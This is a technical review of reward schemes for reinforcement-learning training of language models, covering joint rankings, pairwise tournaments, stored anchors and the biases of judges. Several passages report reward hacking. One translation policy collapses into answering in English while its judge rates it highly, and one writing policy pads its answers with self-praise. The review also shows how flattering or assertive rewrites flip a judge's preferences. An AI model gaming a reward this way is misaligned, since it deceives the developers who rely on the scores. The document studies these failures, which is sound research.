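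Training labels, as well as isolation, may explain the poor result of the independent generative judge. It learned from marks that Gemini gave to translations one at a time, which are much less accurate than the Gemini comparisons used to train GRRM and the Bradley-Terry model. The Bradley-Terry model also scores translations independently, yet it is 13.6 points more accurate on average than the independent generative judge. GRRM adds only another 2.3 points. Better labels may therefore account for most of the gap between GRRM and the independent generative judge, although the Bradley-Terry model also differs in giving continuous scores without written reasoning.

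A developer could therefore use comparisons to train a judge and still score rollouts one at a time. *IRPM* trains generative judges this way. For each pair of a preferred and a rejected answer, the judge evaluates both answers several times, and the method calibrates the scores by comparing the two sets of evaluations. The trained judge scores each answer alone, which avoids the nearly 5,000 comparisons that pairwise judging of 100 answers can require.

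### Training translation policies with each evaluator

An evaluator that is accurate on a fixed test set won't necessarily train a good policy, so Yang and colleagues also trained a policy with each type of reward. They started from Qwen2.5-7B and taught it to reason before translating, using Chinese-English examples with reasoning written by Gemini. They then ran GRPO on about 150,000 examples in 10 languages, with four rollouts per prompt.

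They also changed the training objective because standard GRPO often became unstable partway through training. For rollouts with a positive advantage, they added a supervised term that raises the probability of the whole rollout in proportion to its advantage. Unlike the usual GRPO objective, this term has no clipping, so it keeps reinforcing good translations when clipping would stop the update.

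A separate judge, gpt-oss-120b, then scored each finished translation against a human reference. Yang and colleagues criticise this kind of independent scoring when it is used as a reward. They defend it here, arguing that the reference gives the judge something to compare with and that averages over many sentences are more reliable than the order of four similar candidates.

| Reward | Chinese to English | English to Chinese | English to seven other languages | Challenge, into English | Challenge, into Chinese |
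|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 85.50 | 76.80 | 65.71 | 80.76 | 74.30 |
| BLEURT | 88.21 | 85.52 | 82.00 | 83.35 | 81.85 |
| Bradley-Terry model | 88.86 | 76.99 | 64.93 | 85.60 | 66.91 |
| Independent generative judge | 89.01 | 45.54 | 8.15 | 84.25 | 46.42 |
| GRRM | 89.85 | 87.91 | 83.86 | 87.30 | 84.36 |

GRRM scores highest in every column. BLEURT comes second on average, and training on it gives about three quarters of GRRM's improvement over the starting policy. Unlike GRRM, however, the BLEURT reward needs a human reference for every training sentence.

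Yang and colleagues used this freedom to pair source sentences with target languages for which the dataset had no reference translation, such as German for a Chinese sentence. With DeepSeek-R1 as the judge, this raised the policy's score on the challenge set from 85.90 to 88.58 for translation into English and from 82.55 to 83.33 for translation into Chinese. Scores on the ordinary test sets barely changed.

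The policy still needs training in each language, even though GRRM was trained only on Chinese and English. When Yang and colleagues restricted GRPO to those two languages as well, the score for the seven other languages was 79.18 instead of 83.86.

### The collapse into English

The score of 8.15 for the independent generative judge reflects a collapse rather than a gradual loss of quality. When asked to translate English into another language, the policy tended to answer in English. Its rewards rose quickly to near the maximum, so the judge evidently scored these answers highly. The Bradley-Terry model rewarded the same fault, but the damage was smaller.

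*Mending the Holes* (Liu, Ouyang et al., 2026) found the same weakness in other reference-free evaluators, including MetricX, which scores translations from −25 to 0. When the task was to translate an English sentence into Chinese, MetricX gave −2.36 to a Korean translation and −3.08 to an English paraphrase, both close to a perfect score. A policy trained on such scores can learn to copy the source, because a copy preserves the meaning perfectly.

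Joint judging probably protects against this because one English answer stands out among three German ones. But if all four rollouts were in English, comparing them would not reveal the fault, and GRRM would have to detect it from the instruction. GRRM works because it penalises wrong-language answers while they are still rare.

Liu and colleagues use a much simpler safeguard. They run a language-identification program on every rollout and give −25 to any in the wrong language. The others receive their MetricX score plus a bonus for covering the words of the source without adding to them. Training with this reward improved three models. For LLaMAX3-8B-Alpaca, the average score from a Gemini judge rose from 57.25 to 67.03 over more than 1,400 translation directions. So GRPO can work with independent scores in many languages if a program checks the output language.

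The gap between 8.15 and 83.86 therefore exaggerates what joint judging contributes to translation quality. (DeepSeek-R1's average for the GRRM policy in these languages is also 83.86, so one figure may be a copying error, but no plausible correction would close the gap.) Translation into English allows a fairer comparison, because answering in English is correct. In that direction, GRRM leads the independent generative judge by 0.84 points on the ordinary test set and 3.05 on the challenge set, and the Bradley-Terry model by 0.99 and 1.70.

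Yang and colleagues also repeated the experiment with a policy that translates directly, without reasoning first. Before GRPO, this policy had learned from all the languages, not only Chinese and English. The independent generative judge caused the same collapse, with a mark of 7.13 in the seven languages. The Bradley-Terry model did not. Its policy averaged 82.7 over the five settings, against 83.4 for GRRM, and was slightly ahead in ordinary English-to-Chinese translation.

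When the Bradley-Terry policy stays in the right language, joint judging adds less than a point on average, far less than it appears to add in the main table. The improvement is still worth having if it takes little extra compute, and it was 2.5 points on the challenge set into English.

### BLEURT, MetricX and later judges

Training on BLEURT gives the best BLEURT scores in four of the five settings, as expected, since the reward and the test are the same metric. In English-to-Chinese, for example, the BLEURT-trained policy scores 67.09 on BLEURT, compared with 64.80 for the GRRM-trained policy. But the language-model judge rates the GRRM-trained policy higher, at 87.91 compared with 85.52.

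The disagreement also affects comparisons with other systems. One such comparison is between SeedX-PPO, a seven-billion-parameter translation model trained with reinforcement learning, and the version of the GRRM policy with the additional target languages. On the challenge set, BLEURT scores SeedX-PPO higher in both directions, and DeepSeek-R1 scores it lower. To check whether the result depended on one judge, Yang and colleagues had two later models, GPT-5.6-Luna and DeepSeek-v4-Pro, score the same translations. The judges also received the human reference and an expert's comment on what makes each sentence difficult.

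| Policy | GPT-5.6-Luna, into English | GPT-5.6-Luna, into Chinese | DeepSeek-v4-Pro, into English | DeepSeek-v4-Pro, into Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before GRPO | 82.77 | 75.09 | 76.73 | 66.71 |
| SeedX-PPO | 84.78 | 86.52 | 79.78 | 79.54 |
| GRRM-trained | 89.32 | 87.18 | 85.77 | 82.10 |

Both judges prefer the GRRM policy. They also compared the two systems' translations directly. GPT-5.6-Luna chose the GRRM policy's translation in 55.56% of cases and SeedX-PPO's in 40.15%, with the rest tied. Nearly all of that lead comes from translation into English. The split for translation into Chinese is 48.74% to 46.23%, a difference of about five sentences.

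In 91 cases, the two judges agreed with each other but not with BLEURT. They preferred the GRRM policy's translation in 71 of these and SeedX-PPO's in 20. Yang and colleagues examined some of the 91 and found that the judges had caught errors in numbers, terminology and meaning that BLEURT had missed in both systems' translations. This is evidence that the judges are more reliable than BLEURT on hard sentences.

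But MetricX, also run with human references, agrees with BLEURT. It scores SeedX-PPO above the GRRM policy in all five settings, including both directions of the challenge set. So the metrics trained on human ratings favour SeedX-PPO, while the language-model judges favour the GRRM policy. GRRM was trained on a language model's judgements, so the GRRM policy may suit preferences that such models share. Blind ratings by professional translators would help to settle which system translates better.

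The evaluators agree much more on whether GRPO improved the starting policy. BLEURT, MetricX and the language-model judges all give the GRRM-trained policy better scores than the starting policy in every setting, though BLEURT's improvement in ordinary Chinese-to-English translation is only a third of a point. The improvement is real, but its size and the ranking against SeedX-PPO are uncertain.

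### Reasoning in the policy

Yang and colleagues argue that GRRM is fully effective only when the policy also reasons. With GRRM as the reward, the reasoning policy beats the direct one in all five settings. On the challenge set for translation into Chinese, gpt-oss-120b scores the reasoning policy at 84.36 and the direct policy at 79.35.

The policy's written reasoning shows how this could help. For "The grass is always greener on the other side", the reasoning rejects a literal translation in favour of the Chinese proverb "this mountain looks higher than that one". For a Chinese joke about introverts that uses the letter E, it identifies the E as "extrovert", and the policy produces "INTJs are always putting on an extroverted front". A direct translator cannot test such alternatives before it answers.

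The size of the effect is uncertain because the two policies differed in other ways. The reasoning policy had learned only from Chinese and English, so it started behind in the seven other languages, at 65.71 against 75.33, and had more to gain from GRPO. The supervised term in the training objective was also ten times as strong for the direct policy, which may have kept it closer to translations it already produced. The reasoning policy's lead after training is consistent with a benefit from reasoning, but the runs don't show that reasoning is necessary, since GRRM also raised the direct policy's average from 78.0 to 83.4.

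### Choosing the best of four

A developer can also use GRRM without training the policy, by sampling four translations and keeping the one that GRRM scores highest. This selection raised the starting policy's average mark from 77.36 to 82.47 on four test sets for translation between Chinese and English. Training the policy with GRRM raised the average to 87.60 with a single sample, so selection achieved about half the gain from training.

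After training, selection adds only 0.65 points. Either the trained policy's four samples differ less in quality, or GRRM is less able to tell them apart. In both cases, further training against the same judge may improve the policy little.

For the direct policy, ordinary beam search does almost as well as GRRM. Beam search keeps several high-probability partial translations as it generates, and it needs no judge. Before GRPO training, it averaged 80.19, compared with 80.38 for GRRM's choice among four samples. Beam search is impractical for the reasoning policy because the policy's long analyses would make the search too slow.

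### Small groups, slow judgements and poor candidates

Yang and colleagues trained GRRM on at most four candidates at a time and warn that its accuracy may fall in much larger groups. They therefore used four rollouts per prompt, and they cite evidence that training with small groups and larger batches works as well as training with large groups. Someone who wants 16 rollouts would have to train a new judge or split the rollouts into sets, as Niu and colleagues do. Splitting them would require GRRM's scores to mean the same thing in every set, and the margin reward doesn't train GRRM for this.

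The judge also has to write its analysis before it gives any scores. One joint judgement is about 1.5 times as fast as scoring each candidate with an independent generative judge. The speed-up is much smaller than the number of candidates, presumably because comparing several translations takes more words than reviewing one. CometKiwi and the Bradley-Terry model need much less compute because they produce a score without writing any text. Given the Bradley-Terry model's results for the direct policy, a developer with a fixed compute budget might do better with that model, a language check and more rollouts, but Yang and colleagues' experiments don't compare rewards at equal compute.

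Joint judging can also go wrong when every candidate is poor, because the best of four bad translations may receive a high score. Yang and colleagues suggest that an absolute metric would penalise the group more effectively, but this is only partly true under GRPO, which subtracts the group's mean score. If an independent judge gives four bad translations 3, 2, 1 and 2, and GRRM gives them 9, 8, 7 and 8, both sets become +1, 0, −1 and 0, so the low absolute scores have no effect on the update.

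The joint judge does more harm only if it exaggerates the differences between translations. Subtracting the mean from scores of 9, 5, 1 and 5 would give +4, 0, −4 and 0, and the policy would move four times as strongly towards a translation that is only the least bad. Low absolute scores are useful if the training program uses them before subtracting the mean, for example to skip the group.

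## Pairwise contests, tournaments and stored anchors

GRRM takes at most four translations at once, and some judges take only two answers. A developer can still rank eight rollouts by having a judge make many small comparisons and combining the results. This needs no specially trained judge, since a general language model can be prompted to pick the better of two answers. But every comparison requires a judge call, and even a short training run covers thousands of groups. Most work on these methods therefore aims to get a good ranking from fewer calls.

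### Every pair

The most thorough method compares each rollout with every other. G rollouts form G(G − 1)/2 pairs, so a group of eight takes 28 calls. The reward is the win rate:

$$r_i = \frac{\mathrm{wins}_i}{G-1}$$

A rollout that beats five of its seven opponents gets 5/7, or 0.71. Some developers judge each pair in both orders to cancel any preference for the answer that comes first. This takes 56 calls for a group of eight.

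If the judge's verdicts are all consistent with a single ranking, the best rollout wins seven times, the next six times, and so on down to zero. The win rates are then evenly spaced, like the ranks from the linear rule of Niu and colleagues, however large or small the gaps in quality are. Win rates reflect the size of those gaps only when the judge's verdicts on close answers vary, which brings those answers' win counts closer together on average.

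*RRC* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) rewards each rollout for its number of wins. Its judges write an analysis before choosing between two answers, and they choose the better one more reliably than conventional reward models do. Most of that advantage disappeared when the training program turned the judge's output into a score in the usual way, by comparing each rollout with the policy's most likely answer and using the probability that the judge assigns to the verdict "the rollout is better". Once the judge has written its analysis, that probability tends to be close to 0 or 1. In a related judge that assessed answers one at a time, 88% of the probabilities were below 0.1 or above 0.9. The reward is therefore nearly binary and has the same problem of ties.

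### One opponent or a fixed panel

Comparing every rollout with a single reference takes only seven calls. *Writing-Zero* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2025) picks the reference at random from the group. A rollout gets +1 if it beats the reference and −1 if it doesn't, and these numbers serve directly as advantages.

With a consistent judge, the rollout ranked ρ wins if the reference is one of the G − ρ rollouts below it and loses if the reference is one of the ρ − 1 above it. Its average reward over all possible references is

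$$\frac{G-\rho}{G-1} - \frac{\rho-1}{G-1} = \frac{G+1-2\rho}{G-1}$$

For eight rollouts, the expected reward falls in even steps from +1 for the best to −1 for the worst. So seven calls give the same reward on average as 28, but with much more noise, because in any one group the reward has only two levels and its sign for a given rollout depends on which reference the program drew.

Jia and colleagues discard the most lopsided groups. With 16 rollouts, they drop a prompt if at least 13 verdicts agree. A consistent judge will produce this result whenever the reference is among the best three or the worst three, so the filter should remove more than a third of the groups, wasting the compute spent on them.

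They used this reward to train Qwen3-32B-Base, mainly on Chinese writing tasks, and compared the result with a GRPO baseline that used a conventional reward model. On their own test set, the comparison-trained policy scored 3.84 and the GRPO baseline 2.83. Some of the baseline's answers had turned into gibberish during training, yet it scored higher on WritingBench, 8.87 against 8.29. Its answers were 45% longer, and 22% of their length was spent explaining how well they met the request, compared with under 5% for the comparison-trained policy.

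The difference was smaller when both runs started from a model that had already received supervised training. Human raters preferred the comparison-trained policy's answer in 28 of 166 cases and the other policy's in 18, with no preference in the remaining 120. The 28 to 18 split could easily be due to chance.

The pairwise judge was less accurate than the conventional reward model on the team's two sets of writing preferences, scoring 57.5% against 64.7% on one and 54.8% against 62.8% on the other. It still trained the better policy, possibly because it was harder to exploit. But the two evaluators also differed in training data and in whether they reasoned in writing, so the better result can't be attributed to pairwise comparison alone.

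The second variant of RRC compares each rollout with a fixed panel of reference answers, which an unchanging policy writes before training starts. The reward is again the number of wins. Wang and colleagues present this as the cheaper variant, but it saves calls only if the panel has fewer than (G − 1)/2 answers, or at most three for a group of eight. They used eight, which takes 64 calls. (They also describe the cost of comparing all pairs as growing like G log G, although it grows with the square of G.)

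The table gives their results for an eight-billion-parameter policy that reasons before answering, with a judge of the same size.

| Reward | Judge calls per group | Training time | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional reward model | 8 | 8.2 h | 33.2% |
| Judge's probability | 8 | 10.5 h | 35.8% |
| Wins over the rest of the group | 28 | 13.2 h | 38.7% |
| Wins over a fixed panel | 64 | 10.6 h | 39.4% |

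Taking a majority vote over eight judgements of each comparison raised the last two scores to 40.0% and 41.3%.

Comparing rollouts with a fixed panel of answers took less time than comparing all pairs of rollouts, despite requiring more than twice as many calls. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the panel's answers being ready in advance, but that can't explain the difference, because comparing rollouts with one another needs no extra answers.

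They also tested whether the gains came simply from using the judge more. With a smaller judge and an equal number of calls, comparing against more opponents worked better than repeating votes against one reference. Wins over the group reached 36.4% on AlpacaEval 2.0 and wins over the panel reached 35.8%, compared with 32.8% for repeated votes.

The two teams disagree about where opponents should come from. Jia and colleagues considered reusing a good answer from an earlier training step, but found that the policy soon surpassed it. Wang and colleagues object to drawing opponents from the current policy, because these improve during training and the same answer then earns a lower reward. This matters little under GRPO, which subtracts the group's mean reward and so removes any drop that all the rollouts share. The group still provides a training signal as long as some rollouts beat an opponent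 that others lose to. If the policy beats every opponent every time, all the rollouts get the top reward and there is no signal.

### A seeded knockout

*ArenaRL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trains agents that use search and map tools to plan trips and write research reports. The rollouts are long, so comparing all 28 pairs in a group of eight would take a lot of compute. ArenaRL instead uses a knockout tournament, which needs only seven matches: four in the first round, two in the second, and the final.

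The weakness of a knockout is the draw. With random pairings and a judge that is always right, the second-best rollout meets the best in the first round one time in seven, and then finishes in the bottom half. It meets the best at some point before the final three times in seven. ArenaRL therefore seeds the draw, as tennis tournaments do:

1. The policy writes one rollout by always choosing the most likely token, and seven more by random sampling.
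2. The judge compares each of the seven with the first and scores both. These scores put the eight in a provisional order.
3. The top seed plays the bottom seed, the second plays the seventh, and so on. Winners advance until one remains.
4. The program ranks the rollouts by how far they got and uses their total scores to separate those that lost in the same round. It then spaces the ranks evenly and standardises them.

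This makes 14 matches. The judge compares the two responses in each match in both orders, so a group takes 28 calls. Judging every pair once would also take 28 calls, and judging every pair in both orders would take 56.

Zhang and colleagues trained a policy with each of several formats, using groups of eight. They scored each policy by its win rate against answers from strong commercial models on their travel-planning benchmark.

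| Format | Matches per group | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 0 | 16.4% |
| Comparison with one reference | 7 | 27.8% |
| Swiss system (opponents with equal records meet) | 12 | 28.3% |
| Double elimination, random draw | 14 | 30.2% |
| Seeded knockout | 14 | 32.5% |
| All pairs | 28 | 32.9% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the seeded knockout is almost as accurate as comparing all pairs. But the benchmark has only 250 queries, so each win rate has a standard error of about three points. Every format clearly improved the policy, but the results don't establish that seeding beats double elimination. The paper also doesn't report how often each format recovered the order that comparing all pairs would have given.

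With groups of 16, the seeded knockout reached 41.8%, while GRPO with independent scores stayed at 16.4%, no better than the starting policy. The setup favoured ArenaRL because its judge, like the final evaluation, covered the agent's reasoning and tool calls as well as the answer, while the GRPO judge read only the answer. One of the two final evaluators was also the training judge.

Much of ArenaRL's gain on research reports came from finishing the task at all. Its policy produced a valid report for 99 of 100 prompts, compared with 17 for the GRPO policy. The writing experiments are a fairer test because they involve no tools. ArenaRL averaged 80.3 across the three writing benchmarks, and GRPO averaged 73.6.

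### Repeated tournaments

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tournament-GRPO*, a different team from GRRM's, use random draws and deal with bad luck by running the tournament several times. The procedure for eight rollouts is:

1. Shuffle the rollouts.
2. Split them into pairs or into groups of four.
3. Show the judge each small group with the prompt and a rubric. The judge picks one winner from a pair, or two from a group of four.
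4. Give each winner one point and send it to the next round.
5. Shuffle, split and judge again until one rollout remains (with pairs) or two remain (with fours).
6. Run the whole tournament M times and add up the points.
7. Rescale the totals so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. Add 1 for a rollout in the correct format, and pass the result to GRPO.

If s is a rollout's total, and the lowest and highest totals in its group are L and H, the rescaling is

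$$r_i = \frac{s_i - L}{H - L}$$

One tournament in pairs takes seven calls. In fours, it takes three longer ones, two in the first round and one in the second.

Suppose the rollouts are A to H, from best to worst, the judge is always right, and M is 3. The first draw pairs A with B, C with D, E with F, and G with H. The winners A, C, E and G get a point each. In the second round, A beats C and E beats G, and A then beats E in the final. A has three points, E has two, and C and G have one each. B gets nothing, even though it is the second-best rollout, because it met A straight away. Two more draws correct most of this:

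| Rollout | First | Second | Third | Total | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 | 1.00 |
| B | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 0.44 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0.33 |
| D | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.11 |
| E | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0.22 |
| F | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.11 |
| G | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.11 |
| H | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.00 |

E is still above D, and D ties with F and G. More tournaments would remove these chance results, but the rewards would not become evenly spaced. The next table shows the values they approach after very many draws with a consistent judge.

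| True rank | All pairs | Tournaments in pairs | Tournaments in fours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.86 | 0.48 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.71 | 0.33 | 0.43 |
| 4 | 0.57 | 0.23 | 0.31 |
| 5 | 0.43 | 0.15 | 0.19 |
| 6 | 0.29 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| 7 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| 8 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

A tournament in which rollouts compete in pairs strongly favours the single best rollout. After GRPO's standardisation, that rollout gets an advantage of 2.3, compared with 1.5 when the judge compares all pairs. Only the top three rollouts in the tournament have positive advantages. When rollouts compete in groups of four, the best two always advance together, so repeating the tournament cannot separate them. If tournaments train a better policy than comparing all pairs, the way they space the advantages could be the reason.

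Real judges aren't consistent. In one example from Yang and colleagues, with pairs and M = 2, the highest total in the group was three points. Each tournament's winner gets three points, so two different rollouts must have won, and each must have lost its first match in the other tournament.

### Results on Deep Research Bench

Yang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to search the web and write long answers, with eight rollouts per prompt. The larger Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct served as the judge, both during training and on Deep Research Bench, a test of research reports. The untrained policy scored 32.13. These are the scores for the alternatives to tournaments:

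| Reward | After epoch 1 | After epoch 2 |
|---|---|---|
| One overall mark per rollout | 38.60 | 32.14 |
| Separate mark for each rubric criterion | 42.79 | 41.20 |
| GDPO (normalises each criterion separately) | 40.61 | 50.71 |
| Win rate over all pairs | 46.25 | 50.57 |

And these are the scores for the ten tournament settings:

| M | Pairs, epoch 1 | Pairs, epoch 2 | Fours, epoch 1 | Fours, epoch 2 |
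|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42.40 | 50.20 | 48.79 | 53.14 |
| 2 | 51.01 | 52.96 | 49.99 | 53.64 |
| 3 | 52.28 | 47.81 | 42.60 | 46.04 |
| 4 | 46.33 | 55.04 | 49.90 | 50.32 |
| 8 | 46.98 | 53.84 | 41.17 | 55.09 |

The best tournament score is 52.28 after the first epoch and 55.09 after the second. That puts tournaments 6.0 points ahead of the best alternative at first and 4.4 points ahead later. (The abstract's lead of 4.52 is over all pairs, but GDPO did slightly better than all pairs by then.)

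The two best scores come from different settings, and neither setting did well at both checkpoints. The score for pairs with M = 3 fell from 52.28 to 47.81, while groups of four with M = 8 had the lowest tournament score after the first epoch. Yang and colleagues suggest that pairs suit early training, when rollouts differ widely, and that groups of four suit later training, when the differences are subtle.

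Noise is a simpler explanation. Each score comes from a single training run, and there is no obvious reason why performance in pairs after the first epoch should drop by six points when M goes from 3 to 4. The ten settings average 47.1 after the first epoch and 51.8 after the second, only about one point above all pairs each time. If the settings differed only by luck, with a spread this wide we would expect the best to score about six points above the average at the first checkpoint and five at the second. The best scores are actually 5.1 and 3.3 points above it, so the top scores are no reason to prefer a particular setting.

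The evidence for tournaments as a whole is better. Yang and colleagues had another model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, score the policies from the end of the first epoch. The four tournament policies it scored, all trained with fours, got between 38.6 and 43.1, compared with 35.5 for all pairs, 33.5 for GDPO and 24.2 for separate criterion marks. Even the M = 3 policy beat all pairs, although the training judge had scored it nearly four points lower. Both evaluators ranked M = 2 and M = 4 as the top two of the four, but in different orders. Repeating this evaluation three times changed the scores very little, which shows that the evaluator is consistent but not that a second training run would give the same result.

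Tournaments also beat independent scoring with a smaller policy and with a different training judge. After two epochs, a three-billion-parameter policy scored 45.9 to 48.9 with tournaments, against 41.7 with scoring each criterion independently. With Qwen3-30B-A3B as the training judge, the scores were 49.3 to 55.8 against 47.7. Yang and colleagues didn't test comparing all pairs or GDPO in these settings. On HealthBench-Professional, a medical benchmark, comparing all pairs scored 51.7, within the tournaments' range of 51.1 to 52.5.

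Tournaments take less time than comparing all pairs but far more than independent scoring. The times here are for the first epoch, with tournaments run in pairs.

| Reward | Judge calls per group | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| Independent scoring (average of five methods) | 8 | 11.5 h |
| One tournament | 7 | 59.7 h |
| Two tournaments | 14 | 62.9 h |
| Three tournaments | 21 | 67.8 h |
| Four tournaments | 28 | 73.1 h |
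| All pairs | 28 | 88.6 h |

The number of calls doesn't determine the time. One tournament makes fewer calls than independent scoring but takes five times as long, while each further tournament adds only three to five hours. Some independent methods also make many more than eight calls, because they mark five to seven criteria separately for each rollout. Tournament rounds must run in sequence, but that can't fully explain the time, since comparing all pairs involves no rounds and took longest. Perhaps the policies trained on comparisons wrote longer answers or searched more, which would slow down every step.

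Comparing methods after equal numbers of epochs ignores a large difference in training time. If GDPO took about as long as the average independent method, it reached 50.71 in under a day, after two epochs. Three tournaments took nearly three days to reach 52.28, after one epoch.

### Stored anchors

All of these tournaments discard their verdicts after each training step, so the judge starts afresh when a prompt recurs. *RankBuffer* (2026) instead keeps some old answers, ranked by quality, and judges new answers against them. Its code is in the same public account as Tournament-GRPO's, so the two projects probably share authors.

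Each prompt starts with four stored answers, called anchors, from Nectar, a public collection of ranked answers. A training step then goes as follows:

1. **Insertion.** The judge reads the anchors from worst to best, together with one rollout, and decides where the rollout belongs. Four anchors leave five places: below the worst, above the best, and three gaps in between. This takes one call per rollout, and all eight calls can run at once.
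2. **Local ranking.** If several rollouts land in the same place, the judge ranks them in one joint call.
3. **Reward.** The program joins the local rankings into one order and spaces the rewards evenly from −1 to +1.
4. **Buffer update.** If any rollouts land above the top anchor, the best of them becomes the new top anchor. The same rule applies in reverse at the bottom. If three or more rollouts land in one gap between anchors, the middle one becomes an anchor there. The program removes an inner anchor if no rollout lands next to it for three epochs.

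Suppose one rollout lands between the second and third anchors, three land between the third and fourth, and four land above the fourth. The judge makes eight insertion calls and two local ranking calls, ten in all. The best of the top four and the middle one of the three join the buffer, which now has six anchors. The main experiment averaged about nine calls per group, and the buffers grew to an average of 7.5 anchors over four epochs.

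That experiment trained Qwen3-8B on 1,000 prompts and also ran the rival methods with the same judge. The last column averages scores on the benchmarks AlpacaEval 2.0, Arena-Hard, WritingBench and WildBench, which uses requests from real users.

| Reward | Calls per group | Judge tokens (millions) | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent scoring, GRPO | 8 | 25 | 53.06 |
| Independent scoring, DAPO | 8 | 24 | 53.44 |
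| RRC, fixed panel of seven | 56 | 201 | 51.61 |
| All pairs, ranked by win rate | 28 | 188 | 56.38 |
| Tournament-GRPO, M = 3 | 21 | 157 | 56.82 |
| RankBuffer | about 9 | 89 | 57.27 |
| ArenaRL | 28 | 155 | 57.47 |
| RRC, wins over the group | 28 | 201 | 57.71 |

RankBuffer scores 3.8 points higher than DAPO, the best of the independent-scoring methods. Five of the six comparison methods are within 1.4 points of one another. Two of those five, RRC over the group and the all-pairs method, judge the same 28 pairs and convert the wins into almost the same rewards, yet their scores differ by 1.3 points. A gap of that size may be only noise, so the table doesn't show which of the five is best.

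The differences in compute are much clearer. RankBuffer used 44% as many tokens as RRC over the group. (The source gives the same token count for both RRC variants, although one made twice as many calls, so one count must be a copying error. The similar count for all pairs suggests that the fixed panel's count is the wrong one.) RankBuffer needs hardly more calls than independent scoring but 3.5 times as many tokens, because every insertion call includes all the anchors. The prompt puts the new rollout last, so software that caches shared prefixes could process the anchors once for all eight calls and reduce the extra compute.

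In *RankBuffer*'s experiments, RRC's fixed panel did worse than ordinary GRPO, whereas in Wang and colleagues' experiments it was at least as good as comparing rollouts with one another. Wang and colleagues' reference policy isn't public, so *RankBuffer* used the seven Nectar answers to each prompt as the panel. New rollouts soon displaced the Nectar answers from the top of the buffers. The policy's answers had probably become better than the panel's, in which case many rollouts would have beaten the whole panel and tied with one another.

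Local ranking accounts for much of RankBuffer's gain. Without it, rollouts that fall in the same place among the anchors share an average rank, and the score drops to 54.34, less than a point above DAPO. The evidence for updating the buffer is weaker. Freezing the buffer after the first epoch lowered the score to 55.01, but in a version whose first anchors came from the policy's own rollouts, freezing raised the score from 55.34 to 56.54. Starting with two Nectar answers instead of four gave 56.10, and starting with seven gave 56.40. The headline result is the best of six versions with updates, which average 56.35, 2.9 points above DAPO.

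Qwen3-30B-A3B, the judge used in training, also produced all of these scores, with no second evaluator or human raters. The policies trained on independent scores had the same judge, so they could also learn its preferences. But a method that extracts more signal from the judge may also pick up more of its biases, and a second evaluator would help show how much of the lead comes from those biases.

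RankBuffer also relies on each prompt appearing several times in training. A developer who trains on each prompt only once would never reuse a stored rollout, and would need a set of ranked answers for each prompt before training began.

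## How judge errors enter rankings and reported gains

Joint rankings, tournaments and stored anchors all rest on the assumption that a judge compares answers more reliably than it scores them one at a time. The lower saturation rates under joint judging give this assumption some support. But a judge that nearly always finds a difference between answers may still rank them in the wrong order, and a test that uses the same judge will not reveal the mistake.

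### Assertive, wordy and flattering answers

*Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) tested whether features irrelevant to quality sway comparisons more than scores. The judges were four open Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. Each judge compared pairs of answers in both orders, with ties allowed, and also scored each answer on its own from 1 to 7.

One experiment used MT-Bench, a set of conversation prompts with answers from six older models. The team recorded which answer in each pair the judge preferred, had another language model rewrite the losing answer, and asked the judge again. The rewriting model was told to make the answer more assertive, wordier or more flattering without changing its facts or errors. The rewrite reversed the preference in about 35% of cases when the judge compared the two answers directly, but in only 9% when it scored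 each answer separately and the preference was derived from those scores. The gap was similar for all four judges and all three styles.

A second experiment used 400 prompts with formatting rules that a program can check. When two answers both followed every rule and differed only in style, independent scores tied in 85–93% of cases and pairwise comparisons tied in 2–7%, although the judge was instructed to consider only the rules. The team then made rule-breaking answers more assertive and paired them with plain answers that followed the rules. Pairwise accuracy dropped sharply when the assertive answer broke one or two of its three rules, while independent scoring stayed about as accurate.

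Tripathi and colleagues conclude that scoring responses independently is more reliable for instruction following and correctness, and that comparing responses exaggerates small gaps. Jeong, Park and colleagues likewise found in *The Comparative Trap* that pairwise judging strengthens judges' preference for verbosity and an authoritative tone.

The 35% and 9% figures measure stability, not accuracy. A judge that gave every answer a 7 would be perfectly stable but useless as a reward. The formatting experiment is better evidence because a program determined the correct verdict. But a judge can check formatting rules without seeing another answer, and tone doesn't affect whether an answer follows them. In fiction or translation, tone is part of the quality the judge has to assess.

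### Agreement with a reference order

Pairwise comparisons usually agree with a reference order more often than separate scores do. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 judge 7,000 pairs of chatbot answers both ways. Its separate scores out of 100 tied on 59.8% of pairs, and its comparisons tied on 3.9%. With a tie counted as half right, agreement with the reference scores was 60.5% for separate scores and 80.6% for comparisons.

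Most of that gain came from breaking ties. On pairs the judge did not tie, agreement rose only from 75.2% to 81.1%. If comparisons had produced fewer ties but accuracy on untied pairs had stayed at 75.2%, overall agreement would have reached about 74%. In choosing the best of four answers, comparing every pair did worse than scoring once Landesberg accounted for the tokens used.

*Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026) found a similar pattern with two judges from the same family. The stronger judge was more accurate than the weaker one at ranking written descriptions of an agent's behaviour but less accurate at scoring them, because it gave so many extreme scores that half of the relevant pairs tied.

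The gains are smaller when measured against human judgements. *Multi-Dimensional Comparative Scale Construction for Efficient Personalized Subjective Judgment in High-Traffic Applications* (2026) found that comparing news items instead of scoring them improved agreement with people's ratings by 0 to 4 points, depending on the judge and the rating scale. *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026) reports 73% accuracy against a human ranking for comparisons and 63–69% for separate scores. It also estimates that, for two traits of advice, separate scores need about seven judge calls per answer to be as reliable as comparisons with 1.6 calls.

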